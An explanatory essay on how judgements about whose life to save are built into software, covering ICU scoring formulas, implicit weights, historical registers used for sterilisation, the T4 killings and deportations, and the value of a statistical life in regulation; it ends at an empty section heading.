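# Writing the value of human life into software: how it is done, what it has led to, and what safeguards it needs

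## How a judgement about lives becomes a software rule

Some software ranks people for help that could save their lives, and some chooses between actions that endanger different people. Hospitals use such programs to order waiting lists, regulators use them to compare hazards, and engineers build them into vehicles and weapons. Each program contains a judgement about whose death to prevent first or whose risk to accept. Someone may have written that judgement into the code as a rule. It may also follow from the program's goal or training examples, in which case perhaps nobody ever stated it.

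People made these judgements long before they wrote them into software. In the 1940s, when penicillin was new and scarce, an expert committee gave it to American soldiers before civilians, based on how well the drug would work and how fast a man could return to duty. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle decided who could use the few dialysis machines, which do the work of failed kidneys. They considered patients' current health, dependants, prognosis (a forecast of how likely a patient is to survive, or for how long) and social worth (a judgement that one person deserves to live more than another because of character, usefulness or standing). Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) recount both cases in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* and argue that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation". For example, a blood test can help show how long someone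 is likely to live, but deciding whether a longer life should count for more requires a value judgement.

### One formula, worked through

Take an invented hospital with one free intensive-care bed and two patients who will both die without it. The hospital's software computes a score, a single number for each person, and the higher score gets the bed:

score = survival chance in percentage points − age in years

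A 70-year-old with an 80% chance of survival scores 80 − 70 = 10. A 30-year-old with a 45% chance scores 45 − 30 = 15 and gets the bed.

A weight is the number that sets how much one fact about a person counts in a score. Both weights here are 1, so they don't appear in the formula, but they determine which patient gets priority. They make one extra year of age cancel one percentage point of survival. Nobody at the hospital stated that as a moral view. It resulted from subtracting age from survival, which was the simplest formula to type. If age had a weight *w* instead, the two patients would tie when 80 − 70*w* = 45 − 30*w*, which gives *w* = 0.875. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.8 would therefore move priority from the younger patient to the older one.

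The formula also implies an exchange rate between groups, meaning the number of lives in one group that a system treats as equal to one life in another. The rate can be calculated from patients whose scores tie. A 30-year-old with a 40% chance scores 10, the same as the 70-year-old with 80%. A hundred beds would save 40 patients like the first or 80 like the second, so at this point one life at 30 counts as much as two at 70. The rate varies with the patients' chances. A 30-year-old with a 20% chance ties with a 70-year-old who has 60%, which makes one life at 30 count as much as three at 70.

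Perhaps the formula at least approximates some aim that people would recognise. To check, assume that every survivor lives to 85, and add a second 70-year-old with a better forecast:

| Patient | Survival chance | Score | Expected years of life gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-year-old | 45% | 15 | 24.75 |
| 70-year-old | 80% | 10 | 12 |
| 70-year-old, better forecast | 90% | 20 | 13.5 |

The formula ranks the 30-year-old between the two 70-year-olds. It therefore doesn't consistently serve the aim of saving the most lives, which would put both 70-year-olds first, or that of saving the most years of life, which would put the 30-year-old first.

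The hospital might add a threshold, a cut-off at which the decision changes. With a minimum score of 12, the 70-year-old with an 80% chance of survival gets no bed even when one is empty. The survival chance usually comes from a statistical model of past patients. The quantity the model estimates, called its target variable, may differ from what the designers care about. Hospital records show who left the ward alive, so that is easy to use as the target, but patients presumably care about being alive some years later. The formula may include age as a proxy, a recorded fact that stands in for another, such as frailty or the years a person has left. If the survival estimate already accounts for age, the formula counts age twice.

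### Three routes into the code

A hospital could arrive at something like this formula by writing it down, giving the software a goal, or training the software on examples. These routes are fairly close to the three forms of automation that Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan describe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

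An explicit rule is a written instruction about which person to prefer, or which facts about a person may count. A committee agrees on a policy and programmers translate it into code. A large advantage is that anyone who can get the document can read the judgement. But the translation is rarely exact, because policies are often vaguer than code can be. A programmer who fills the gap is making policy, usually without the authority to do so. If the committee wrote "some priority for younger patients", somebody still had to choose a weight of 1 rather than 0.5.

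Now suppose the hospital only tells the software to maximise expected years of life saved. No line in the program gives priority to the young, but a 30-year-old has more years to gain, so the young tend to be favoured. This is an implicit rule, meaning a preference among people that nobody wrote down but that follows from a system's goal, data or training. A real system with a similar goal is the UK's score for liver patients, which ranks people by the survival that a transplant is likely to add.

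In the version of this route that Barocas and colleagues call predictive optimisation, people pick a target variable, and an algorithm finds the weights that best predict it from the data. Any moral argument is then about the target, rather than about how much each fact should count, as it is when people write a rule by hand. Designers do have to name a target, whereas people can write a rule by hand without stating its aim. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work the chapter discusses, found that housing authorities with hand-made rules put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although relieving those households seems closer to the purpose of housing aid. The reasons were hard to recover afterwards. But designers who use predictive optimisation tend to choose whatever target they have data for. Police forecasts often use arrests because no one has a record of all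 crimes, even though many crimes never lead to an arrest.

The remaining route is imitation, in which the hospital supplies the records of a few thousand past admissions and has the software reproduce the doctors' choices. If those doctors tended to favour younger patients, the model will probably carry a negative weight on age, even if no doctor ever admitted to the habit. Barocas and colleagues warn that such models can copy human prejudice and may also reach the usual answers in ways no human would accept, like an essay grader that gives high marks for sophisticated vocabulary. Older "expert systems", in which programmers tried to write out the reasoning of human experts, failed partly because people can't always explain their own reasoning. That difficulty also bears on whether moral judgement can be stated as rules at all.

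Judgements about lives can also enter software through language models, and researchers have begun to test which judgements the models have learned. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) uses kidney dilemmas, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) uses decisions about scarce medical resources. Both papers cite earlier research in which people facing kidney dilemmas disagreed with one another, hesitated and gave unstable answers. A model that always returns one confident choice does not reproduce that hesitation.

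The routes also differ in how easy the result is to repair. Programmers can test and correct a hand-written program line by line. Philosophy Talk's *Should Algorithms Decide?* points out that even the people who trained a learned network may be unable to interpret its weights.

### What a rule may rank

When help is scarce, a rule can rank people by need (how badly and how soon they will suffer without treatment), by prognosis, by how much of the scarce resource their treatment would use, or by social worth. *Allocating limited health care resources*, part of the American Medical Association's ethics code, allows policies to consider urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and the change in quality of life. It limits the circumstances in which policies may consider the resources a patient would need, and it does not allow them to consider social worth.

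The code files both urgency and likelihood of benefit under "medical need", although the two often conflict. Liver transplants, for example, work less well in the sickest patients. A rule that ranks by urgency gives the liver to the person closest to death, while one that ranks by prognosis may give it to someone healthier. Persad and colleagues call sickest-first allocation "inherently flawed" where scarcity persists, because giving a liver to today's sickest patient withholds it from someone whose disease is still progressing and who will be just as sick later. Defenders of sickest-first reply that the sickest patient is dying now, and that a healthier patient may recover unaided or get another chance. That reply has some force when the shortage is brief, but very little when it is permanent.

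Cost is also a question about lives, because a bed that one patient needs for twenty days could instead treat two patients who need it for ten days each.

Social worth has the worst record. Seattle's dialysis policy favoured parents and churchgoers, and one critic wrote that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". Persad and colleagues distinguish social worth from what they call instrumental value, which would give priority to workers who make influenza vaccine during a pandemic. Those workers go first so that other people live, not because their own lives count for more. The distinction is sound, but it can't be seen in software, where a field that adds five points for an occupation looks the same whatever the reason behind it. Similarly, the age term in the hospital's formula could express prognosis, concern for people who have had the fewest years of life,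 or a belief that the young are more useful.

All of this concerns rationing scarce help, where someone will die of an illness whichever patient the software ranks first. Imposing risk is different, because a vehicle that swerves can kill someone who was in no danger until it turned. Most people who think a hospital should save five patients rather than one would still refuse to let a surgeon kill a healthy person for organs that could save five.

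*Building Morality Into Machines*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an early Google patent filing about a self-driving car that has to move because another vehicle blocks its view. The filing assigns a "risk magnitude" of 5,000 to a side-swipe by a truck, 10,000 to being hit from behind, 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle and 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian. If the software multiplies each figure by the chance of the event, a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as much as a 5% chance of being hit by an oncoming vehicle. Because the passengers bear much of the risk from an oncoming vehicle, the ratio between these two figures also determines how much risk the car may shift between them and the pedestrian. The filing does not prove that any car on the road ever used the figures.

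Such a ratio exists even when nobody states it. *How do you quantify morality?* (2016), a post on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, discusses a Los Angeles program for finding abused children. Its errors can lead to a child being taken from a safe home or left in a violent one. O'Neil argues that the builders have to decide how bad one error is relative to the other before they can claim that the program follows any moral decision. She also argues that people who talk about only one of the harms are in effect setting the ratio at zero or infinity.

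### Equal worth and the last bed

Nearly everyone in this field starts from the principle that every human life has equal worth. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, applied it to software in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which affirms the equal worth of every person regardless of religion, ethnic origin, disability and other grounds. The UK Department of Health had already based its 2007 ethical framework for an influenza pandemic, available through HSJ, on the same principle.

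The principle forbids a rule that deducts points for a person's religion, and it counts heavily against using social worth as a criterion, but it doesn't determine which patient to treat. The UK framework adds that mattering equally "does not mean that everyone is treated the same". Its test is that people with an equal chance of benefiting should have an equal chance of treatment. If both patients in the invented hospital had an 80% chance, that would mean something like a coin toss. But one has an 80% chance and the other 45%, so the test doesn't settle who should be treated.

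Several methods can claim to treat the two patients as equals. A lottery gives each the same chance. Saving the most lives counts every life equally and chooses the 70-year-old, because in a hundred such cases 80 people would survive instead of 45. Youngest-first gives everyone a claim to a full span of life and chooses the 30-year-old. Persad and colleagues argue that none of the three is enough on its own. Their proposal, the "complete lives system", favours younger people who haven't yet lived a full life, and also considers prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and instrumental value. But a numerical score that combines these principles has to give each one a weight, and the principle that people have equal worth doesn't determine what those weights should be.

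### From committee to code

Barocas and colleagues argue that software of this kind should be compared with a bureaucracy, because institutions rarely left such decisions to one person's discretion. Bureaucracies use fixed rules to limit arbitrary decisions, and they often add protections such as stated reasons and a chance to object. Code applies fixed rules more strictly, so two patients with the same recorded facts get the same score whoever is on duty. This removes inconsistency but solves no other problem, since even a bad rule can be applied consistently, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes.

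Software that treats every case the same way also repeats the same mistakes, and a fast program can make many before anyone checks. Courts convicted hundreds of British postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of flawed software. According to O'Neil, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 20,000 people.

When many institutions use the same rule, they can all refuse the same people. If three hospitals each turn away one patient in five and judge independently, all three will refuse about one patient in 125. If they share one scoring program, all three will refuse one in five, and a second opinion is useless. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested this on standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably made the same individuals more likely to get bad outcomes everywhere. Sharing a general-purpose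 model across different tasks gave mixed results, so the effect depends on what the institutions share. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) treats such systematic exclusion as the most prominent objection to using one algorithm for every decision of a type. It also examines a complaint about agency, that a single algorithm makes it harder for people to work towards a better outcome and easier for them to game the system.

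The people affected often see none of this. A form has fields only for the facts its designers expected. In one American system for allotting home care, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A caseworker with some discretion could have corrected for that. Software also blurs who made the decision, so a patient who wants to object may not find anyone to object to. The AMA code requires that the policy be explained both to patients who are refused and to the public. A hospital can do this only if somebody there knows the weights and why they were chosen.

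## Registers and forms used to exclude and kill

Governments have also used fixed rules and paperwork to exclude people, and in some cases to kill them. Officials usually defined a category of people, registered everyone in it, coded the records so that clerks could sort them, and set a rule for what would happen to people with a given code. Police, soldiers or doctors then carried out the rule. Most participants handled only one of these five steps. Some of the most damaging records came from offices that had compiled them for harmless reasons.

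### Sterilisation by court order

In 1907 Indiana passed the first American law that allowed compulsory sterilisation, and about thirty states followed. Supporters of these laws believed in eugenics, the idea that a state can improve its population by controlling who has children. One supporter, Harry Laughlin, published a model law that Virginia drew on for its 1924 statute. To test the statute in court, Virginia chose Carrie Buck, a young woman whom it was holding in an institution. Laughlin had never met Buck, but he gave written evidence that she was "feeble-minded" and that the condition was hereditary. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," meaning Buck, her mother and her baby daughter. The daughter later made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised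 more than 60,000 people under such laws.

In Germany, Laughlin's work helped inspire a sterilisation plan that the government drafted in 1932, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on eugenics and the psychiatrist Franz Kallmann. The Nazis took power the next year and issued a sterilisation law on 14 July 1933. *Psychiatry during National Socialism*, a study of an Austrian asylum, quotes the law's central rule, which allowed surgeons to sterilise anyone with a hereditary disease if medical science indicated a high probability that the person's descendants would suffer a serious physical or mental defect.

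That is a prediction with a threshold, although nobody put a number on "high". The prediction was about the health of children who did not exist, so the parent's diagnosis served as a proxy. The most common diagnosis was "congenital feeble-mindedness". Doctors often tested for it with questions about schoolwork and general knowledge, which made poor schooling look like bad heredity.

Special hereditary health courts, each with one judge and two doctors, decided the cases, and a higher court heard appeals. The courts granted the large majority of applications, and surgeons had sterilised about 400,000 people by 1945. The formal safeguards of a hearing, identifiable decision-makers and an appeal protected few people because every court applied the same law, under which a patient could contest the diagnosis but not whether it justified surgery.

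### The T4 form

In 1939 the regime went from sterilising disabled people to killing them. *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination* recounts that the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had argued in 1920 for killing the "incurably ill". The regime killed children first. A decree of 18 August 1939 required midwives and doctors to report disabled children up to the age of three. Three paediatricians judged the reports, according to *Historic review*, a history of child neurology in Germany.

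The larger programme began that September and was later named T4 after its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4. It targeted a wide range of people. *Meldebogen der T4-Aktion (1939/40)*, in German History in Documents and Images, lists mental and physical disabilities together with what the regime treated as social disabilities, such as alcoholism, habitual crime and homosexuality.

To register patients, officials in Berlin sent asylums and nursing homes a form and a sheet of instructions. Staff had to report patients with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy or senile illness who could do no work in the institution, or only simple mechanical work. They also had to report anyone who had lived in institutions for five years or more, anyone in custody as criminally insane, and anyone without German citizenship or "German or related blood". For each patient, they recorded the diagnosis,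 the length of stay, race and citizenship, whether relatives visited, and exactly what work the patient could do. The form therefore gave assessors medical facts along with details about work that they could use to judge a patient's usefulness to the nation.

Many asylum directors did not know what the form was for. Some thought the government wanted to find labour for the war, so they understated what their best workers could do in the hope of keeping them, which made those patients more likely to die.

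*The registration form procedure*, on the T4 memorial site, describes the next step. The programme recruited forty doctors, most of them successful psychiatrists. Headquarters sent copies of each form to three of them, who decided without examining the patient. Each doctor marked a black box in the bottom left-hand corner with a red plus for death or a blue minus for survival. If the three disagreed, a senior expert decided. The programme recorded more than 200,000 patients and killed about 70,000 of them with carbon monoxide at six killing centres. Relatives often received a false cause of death, such as appendicitis or pneumonia.

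T4 had an explicit rule about which facts could count, but no written weights, so the doctors judged whether five years in an asylum or a job in the laundry led to a plus or a minus. The three doctors who assessed each form all had the same few lines in front of them and had accepted the same task, so they could disagree about who should die, but their three opinions were no check on whether anyone should.

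After public protests, the regime officially halted T4 on 24 August 1941. A few months later it ordered the killing to resume in greater secrecy. From then on, staff mostly killed patients in ordinary institutions, by starvation and overdoses, and the central assessors mattered much less.

### Grandparents as a legal category

The Nazis wanted to persecute Jews as a race. No test could identify such a race, so their lawyers used the religion of a person's grandparents as a proxy, which churches, synagogues and registry offices had already recorded. Under a law of 7 April 1933, one Jewish grandparent was enough for most government employees to lose their jobs, though Jews who had fought at the front in the First World War kept theirs until 1935. The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 stripped Jews of full citizenship and banned them from marrying other Germans. A decree that November raised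 the main threshold to three Jewish grandparents.

The encyclopedia article *1939 German census* gives the number of people who fell into each class in May 1939, within Germany's borders of January 1938:

| Grandparents recorded as Jewish | Legal class | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three or four | Jew | 233,846 |
| Two, and the person belonged to a Jewish congregation or had a Jewish spouse | Jew | about 6,000 or 8,500 (estimates differ) |
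| Two, otherwise | "Mixed race, first degree" | 52,005 |
| One | "Mixed race, second degree" | 32,669 |

A clerk could apply this rule as mechanically as a computer, and it overrode how people saw themselves. Of the people in the top row, 213,930 belonged to the Jewish religion. The law classified about 20,000 others as Jews, although they were Christians or had no religion. The law was also circular, because it counted a grandparent who had joined a synagogue as racially Jewish whatever their ancestry.

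The security police had wanted a national register of Jews since 1935. In July 1937 they asked for an extra card in the next census, on which households would state the religion of each member's four grandparents. The census took place on 17 May 1939. Households returned the card in a sealed envelope marked with a promise that only the statistical office would open it.

Historians disagree about whether the office kept that promise. Götz Aly argues that officials immediately copied the answers into police registers. Jutta Wietog, who wrote a dissertation on the Nazi censuses, thinks Aly may have confused the census with another card index. According to Wietog, statisticians worked on the cards until March 1941, releasing information only case by case, and began sending them to local registration offices in April. Systematic deportations from Germany began that October, so even by this account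 local officials had the cards for some months beforehand. Wietog still thinks it unlikely that the cards were used on a large scale to compile transport lists, and the police had other sources, including residents' files and tax records.

Meanwhile, the government had begun marking Jews' names, passports and clothing. In August 1938 it ordered Jews whose first names did not sound Jewish to add "Israel" or "Sara". That October it began stamping a "J" in Jews' passports, and from September 1941 it required Jews over the age of six to wear a yellow star.

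### The Dutch population register

The Netherlands had built an unusually complete population register before Germany invaded. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, director of the national statistics office and former head of the population registration office, praised a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and help both town halls and social researchers. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) recounts how J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor at the registration office, quickly adapted the system under the occupation to create special registers of Jews and of Roma.

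*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes how Jews were registered in the occupied Netherlands. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the German occupation, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone refused, and 160,820 people registered. The Nazis classified 140,001 of them as Jews based on their grandparents. Town clerks copied the details onto cards in the local register and sent the forms to a national inspectorate, which compiled two card catalogues of Jews. The inspectorate gave one catalogue to the German office that selected people for the transit camp at Westerbork.

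The catalogues took several months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, through which the occupiers passed orders to Jews. The German security police didn't wait for them and told towns to hand over lists of their Jewish residents. In mid-July 1942, trains began leaving Westerbork for the death camps.

### Ethnicity in South Africa, Rwanda and the United States

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 created a national register that recorded every person's race, at first as white, coloured (mainly people of mixed descent) or native. The original act classed people as white if they obviously looked white or were generally accepted as white, without counting ancestors, so officials judged skin, hair and social circle. They sometimes put members of one family in different races, and people could apply to change theirs. The vague categories were as usable as exact ones because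 officials had the power to settle doubtful cases. A person's recorded race governed where they could live, whom they could marry and whether they could vote. F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, called the act the system's "cornerstone", as Seltzer and Anderson note. Parliament repealed it in 1991.

In Rwanda, "Hutu" and "Tutsi" were fairly loose terms until the 1930s, when the Belgian colonial administration, which favoured Tutsis on pseudoscientific grounds, used registration to fix each person's ethnic identity. The register and its identity cards remained in use after the Belgians switched their support to the Hutus in 1959 and after independence in 1962. By 1994 local offices were sending the capital monthly statistics and annual population lists, all classified by ethnicity. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that the organisers of that year's genocide used this information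 to plan the killing and help carry it out, but add that nobody had yet worked out the register's role in detail. It is better known that militias at roadblocks demanded identity cards from travellers and killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi.

American officials had also coded people by group. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in 1884, they issued brass tags with a different shape for each tribe, a letter for each band and a number for each person. An officer looking for poachers later walked along a line of men and picked out the ones he wanted by reading their tags.

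The internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War drew on census counts. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau published the first of several special counts of Japanese Americans, based on the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for small districts called tracts. It then sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal, and supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The army removed about 120,000 people from their homes, most of them American citizens.

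None of this required a list of names. If a map shows, say, fourteen Japanese Americans on one block, the army knows where to post notices and how many people to expect. Seltzer and Anderson call such fine-grained counts "mesodata". Promises of confidentiality usually cover only records that identify individuals, so the bureau could help the army and still claim to have kept its word. But its director had shown himself willing to break the promise even before Congress lifted census confidentiality in March 1942. In a 2001 article, Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive evidence that the bureau had released names. In 2007 they reported that it had released the names of 79 people in the Washington area in 1943.

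### How much did the records matter?

Punched-card machines have drawn the most attention, because they were the nearest thing to a computer in the 1930s. Clerks recorded each answer as a hole in a numbered position on a card, and a machine could count or sort the cards by any column. In the German census of 1933, a hole in position 3 of one column meant that the person was Jewish. Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, supplied the machines. The journalist Edwin Black argues in *IBM and the Holocaust* that the machines allowed Hitler to "automate his persecution of the Jews", from identification in censuses to deportation and forced labour.

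The historian David Cesarani, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, accepted that the Nazis used the machines to count Jews, run camps and help organise railways. But he wrote that the machines "did not identify Jews" and only sped up the processing of data that people had collected. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* gives much the same account. The killers found people through paper files, compulsory self-registration and neighbours who pointed out where Jews lived. When the concentration camp headquarters adopted the machines in 1942, it used them to manage living prisoners, for example to find tailors and send them where the SS wanted them.

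This dispute is older than Black's book. Luebke and Milton (1994), in *Locating the victim*, treated census-taking and tabulating machines as part of the history of Nazi persecution. Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, replied that punched cards had a "nonrole", and tried to rebut the argument that the authorities used the censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 in the Holocaust. "Nonrole" seems too strong. The American block maps show that a count can help an army without naming anyone, and a machine that finds tailors for the SS helps run a camp. But Black's claim about identification has little support, since a machine can sort cards by religion only after people have been asked their religion and have answered.

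There is a better case that the registers themselves mattered, and it rests largely on the Netherlands. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, an essay for the Anne Frank House, give these figures:

| Country | Jewish population | Killed | Share killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | more than 25,000 | 38% |
| France | 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% |

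At the Belgian death rate, about 53,000 Dutch Jews would have died instead of 104,000. The dispute is over how much the register contributed to that difference of some 51,000 deaths.

The historian Johan Blom, whose work Croes summarises, gave the most weight to an efficient Dutch bureaucracy with a nearly complete register and identity cards that were hard to forge. Seltzer and Anderson also think the register was important, and point to what looks like a natural experiment. Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they argue that the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering.

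Other evidence weakens that argument considerably. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that about 25,000 of the people who registered were refugees from the German Reich. Croes found no difference in survival nationwide between Jews of Dutch and German nationality, though Jews of other nationalities survived more often. German Jews did survive more often in Amsterdam, but some of them held posts on the Jewish Council there and could delay the deportation of others.

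Griffioen and Zeller explain the gap by factors other than the register. In the Netherlands the German police controlled the deportations almost alone and relied on deception. They issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and withdrew them one by one, and for months they left hospitals and orphanages alone, so that people thought they were safe there. In Belgium the police made violent mass arrests, and the remaining Jews quickly went into hiding. More than 90% of Belgium's Jews were immigrants or refugees, many of whom had fled persecution before. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the police had already deported most of the Jews they would deport.

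This explanation is persuasive, but the register may still have made the deception feasible. To send call-up orders to individuals and exempt them one at a time, police need to know who everyone is and where they live.

Croes disputes the register theory on different grounds. With Peter Tammes, he matched wartime lists of 126,619 Jews in 306 towns against a memorial book of the dead. Survival rates varied widely between towns, with 52% of Jews surviving in Enschede, 23% in the city of Groningen and 19% in Winterswijk. Since every town had registered Jews in the same way, Croes concludes that near-complete registration cannot explain the low national rate. He points instead to how ferociously police in some areas hunted for people in hiding.

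The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Registration was the same in both towns, so it can't explain why Enschede's death rate differed from Winterswijk's, but it could still have raised both. The variation does show that registration didn't doom people by itself. The Germans also ordered Jews in Belgium and occupied France to register in 1940, so the comparison is between a more complete register and less complete ones. With only three countries, which differed in many other ways, nobody can say how many of the 51,000 deaths depended on the more complete register.

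Records probably mattered most where the people around the victims couldn't identify them. About 85% of Dutch Jews came from families that had lived in the country for centuries, and most were well integrated. By contrast, three-quarters of the Jews killed in the Holocaust lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, many of them in mostly Jewish communities that the killers could find without a census. In Rwanda, neighbours often needed no list to identify victims, but militiamen at roadblocks relied on identity cards. T4 used its form to choose victims rather than find them, because the patients were already in institutions.

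### From paper files to software

These systems differ from a hospital's scoring program mainly in their aim. A hospital with two patients and one free bed turns one patient away for lack of a bed, and will treat both if another becomes free. A patient whose T4 form had a red plus stayed marked for death even if the asylum had spare beds. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since T4's administrators also calculated how much food the killings had saved. Still, T4 could not be corrected by pointing out the harm it did, because harm was its purpose. If an intensive-care rule puts disabled patients at a disadvantage while trying to save the most lives, its designers can be shown the harm and asked to find a rule that does less of it.

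Whether an error does harm also depends on what the system is for. A missing record can lead to a patient's death when software ranks people for treatment, but under persecution a missing record or a forged identity card could save someone's life. More complete data and more accurate classification, which are common remedies for unfair software, would have helped the killers if applied to the Dutch register or the T4 form.

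Some of the same mechanics do apply to software. Somebody has to choose where a category ends, and moving the limit from one grandparent to three changed the legal position of tens of thousands of people. The people who build or adapt such a system need not share the aim it ends up serving. Seltzer and Anderson found that career opportunity and professional zeal seemed to matter more to the officials in their twentieth-century cases than ideology, patriotism and fear. Lentz was a highly regarded specialist in population registration, and Dedrick in statistical methods.

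The reuse of data is the nearest parallel. Dutch officials designed their register for town halls and researchers, and the German occupiers took it over. Lentz's inspectorate needed months and a room of typists to pick out the people the Germans wanted. One person with a modern database of the same facts could do it in an afternoon. Shortly after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register.

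## Putting numbers on lives in public policy

Governments also put numbers on lives to protect people. A regulator must decide how much industry should spend to prevent a death from air pollution, and a public health service must decide how much to pay for a drug that gives patients another year of life. Many of these decisions rely on one of two figures. The value per statistical life (VSL) is the total amount that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that would prevent, on average, one death among them. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a number, normally from 0 to 1, that represents the quality of health in that year. Analysts enter these figures into software. Neither figure requires records on specific individuals, but either can make one group's lives count for less than another's.

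### Where $14 million comes from

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from a pollutant this year. On average one of them will die, and nobody knows which. If each would pay $140 to remove the risk, together they would pay $14 million to prevent one expected death. The general formula is:

VSL = what a person would pay ÷ the cut in that person's risk of death

Here that means $140 ÷ 0.00001 = $14 million.

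Economists use structured surveys and everyday choices, such as buying a safer car, to estimate what people would pay for a lower risk of death (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*). They also use wages. If workers take a job that pays $1,400 more a year than a similar safe one but carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, their choice implies the same value of $14 million per life. This assumes that they know the risk and could have had the safer job, which isn't always true.

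The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updates its figure every year. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. A rule that costs $10 million for each death it prevents is worth the money at the central value but not at the low one.

The VSL describes how people trade money against tiny risks of death, and it can't be scaled up to certain death. Someone who would pay $140 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying has a VSL of $14 million, but would not agree to be killed for that amount. The VSL is therefore not the price of a person, though it acts like a price in limiting how much a regulator can justify spending to prevent a death.

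Setting the value of a statistical life (VSL) also involves a moral choice about income. People with more money will generally pay more for safety, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to real earnings, so its central value reaches $15.6 million by 2035. If analysts applied the same rule to income differences among people alive today, someone on half the average income would count for half as much. HHS instead uses one average for the whole population, which treats rich and poor alike but departs from the idea that the VSL measures what the people at risk would pay.

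### How the figure enters software

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a program called BenMAP that puts a dollar value on the health effects of changes in air quality. An analyst enters a change in pollution, and the program uses formulas from health studies to estimate how many fewer people will die or fall ill. It then multiplies the number of avoided deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL) and adds the value of the avoided illness. It gives a best estimate and a range for both the health effects and their value.

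When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits that year. Hubbell and Krupnick note that agencies often can't legally base a rule on such totals, but the totals matter a great deal to how an agency justifies a rule in public.

A small change in the VSL can determine whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. Between 2004 and 2008, the George W. Bush administration cut EPA's figure by about 11%, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, a January 2026 Ars Technica article. At $14.1 million per death, a rule that cost $130 million and prevented ten deaths would have benefits of $141 million and pass. If the VSL were 11% lower, the same rule's benefits would be about $125 million and it would fail.

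### The dispute over older people

A single VSL gives every death the same weight, regardless of age. In 2002 and 2003, to assess the Clear Skies bill, the Bush administration's plan for power-plant pollution, EPA published an alternative estimate that valued people over 70 at $2.3 million each and younger people at $3.7 million. The adjustment drew on a British survey in which older people were willing to pay less for safety. It mattered because most of the people air pollution kills are old. Opponents called the adjustment the "senior death discount". In May 2003 EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would not use it in decisions, and the White House budget office advised other agencies against it.

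Supporters of a discount for older people can point out that preventing a death at 20 usually adds several times as many years as preventing one at 80. But willingness to pay doesn't fall in proportion to the years people have left. Someone with ten years to live may value each year highly, and may have savings and few other uses for the money. Studies disagree about how willingness to pay changes with age, though many find that it peaks in middle age. Counting older people for less because they would pay less would also be inconsistent, since the same reasoning would justify counting poor people for less, which agencies refuse to do.

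The dispute continues in a less visible form, because HHS also publishes a value for each year of life. Kearsley calculates it by dividing the VSL of $14.1 million by the years that an average 40-year-old has left, with future years counted for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40.7 remaining years count as 23.1, which gives about $611,000 per year of life. HHS uses this figure when an analysis measures benefits in years of life instead of deaths.

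Now take a 75-year-old who would live exactly ten more years if a rule prevented their death:

| What the analyst counts | Discount rate | Value of preventing this death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | Either | $14.1 million |
| Years of life | 3% | $5.2 million |
| Years of life | 7% | $7.2 million |

An analyst who counts years of life therefore values this death at about 37% of the standard figure, a far larger reduction than the one EPA gave up in 2003. Raising the discount rate to 7% increases the value to about 51%, because the same $14.1 million is spread over fewer discounted years and each year is worth more. The discount rate thus affects how much old people count, which few people would guess from its name.

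### EPA stops pricing the deaths

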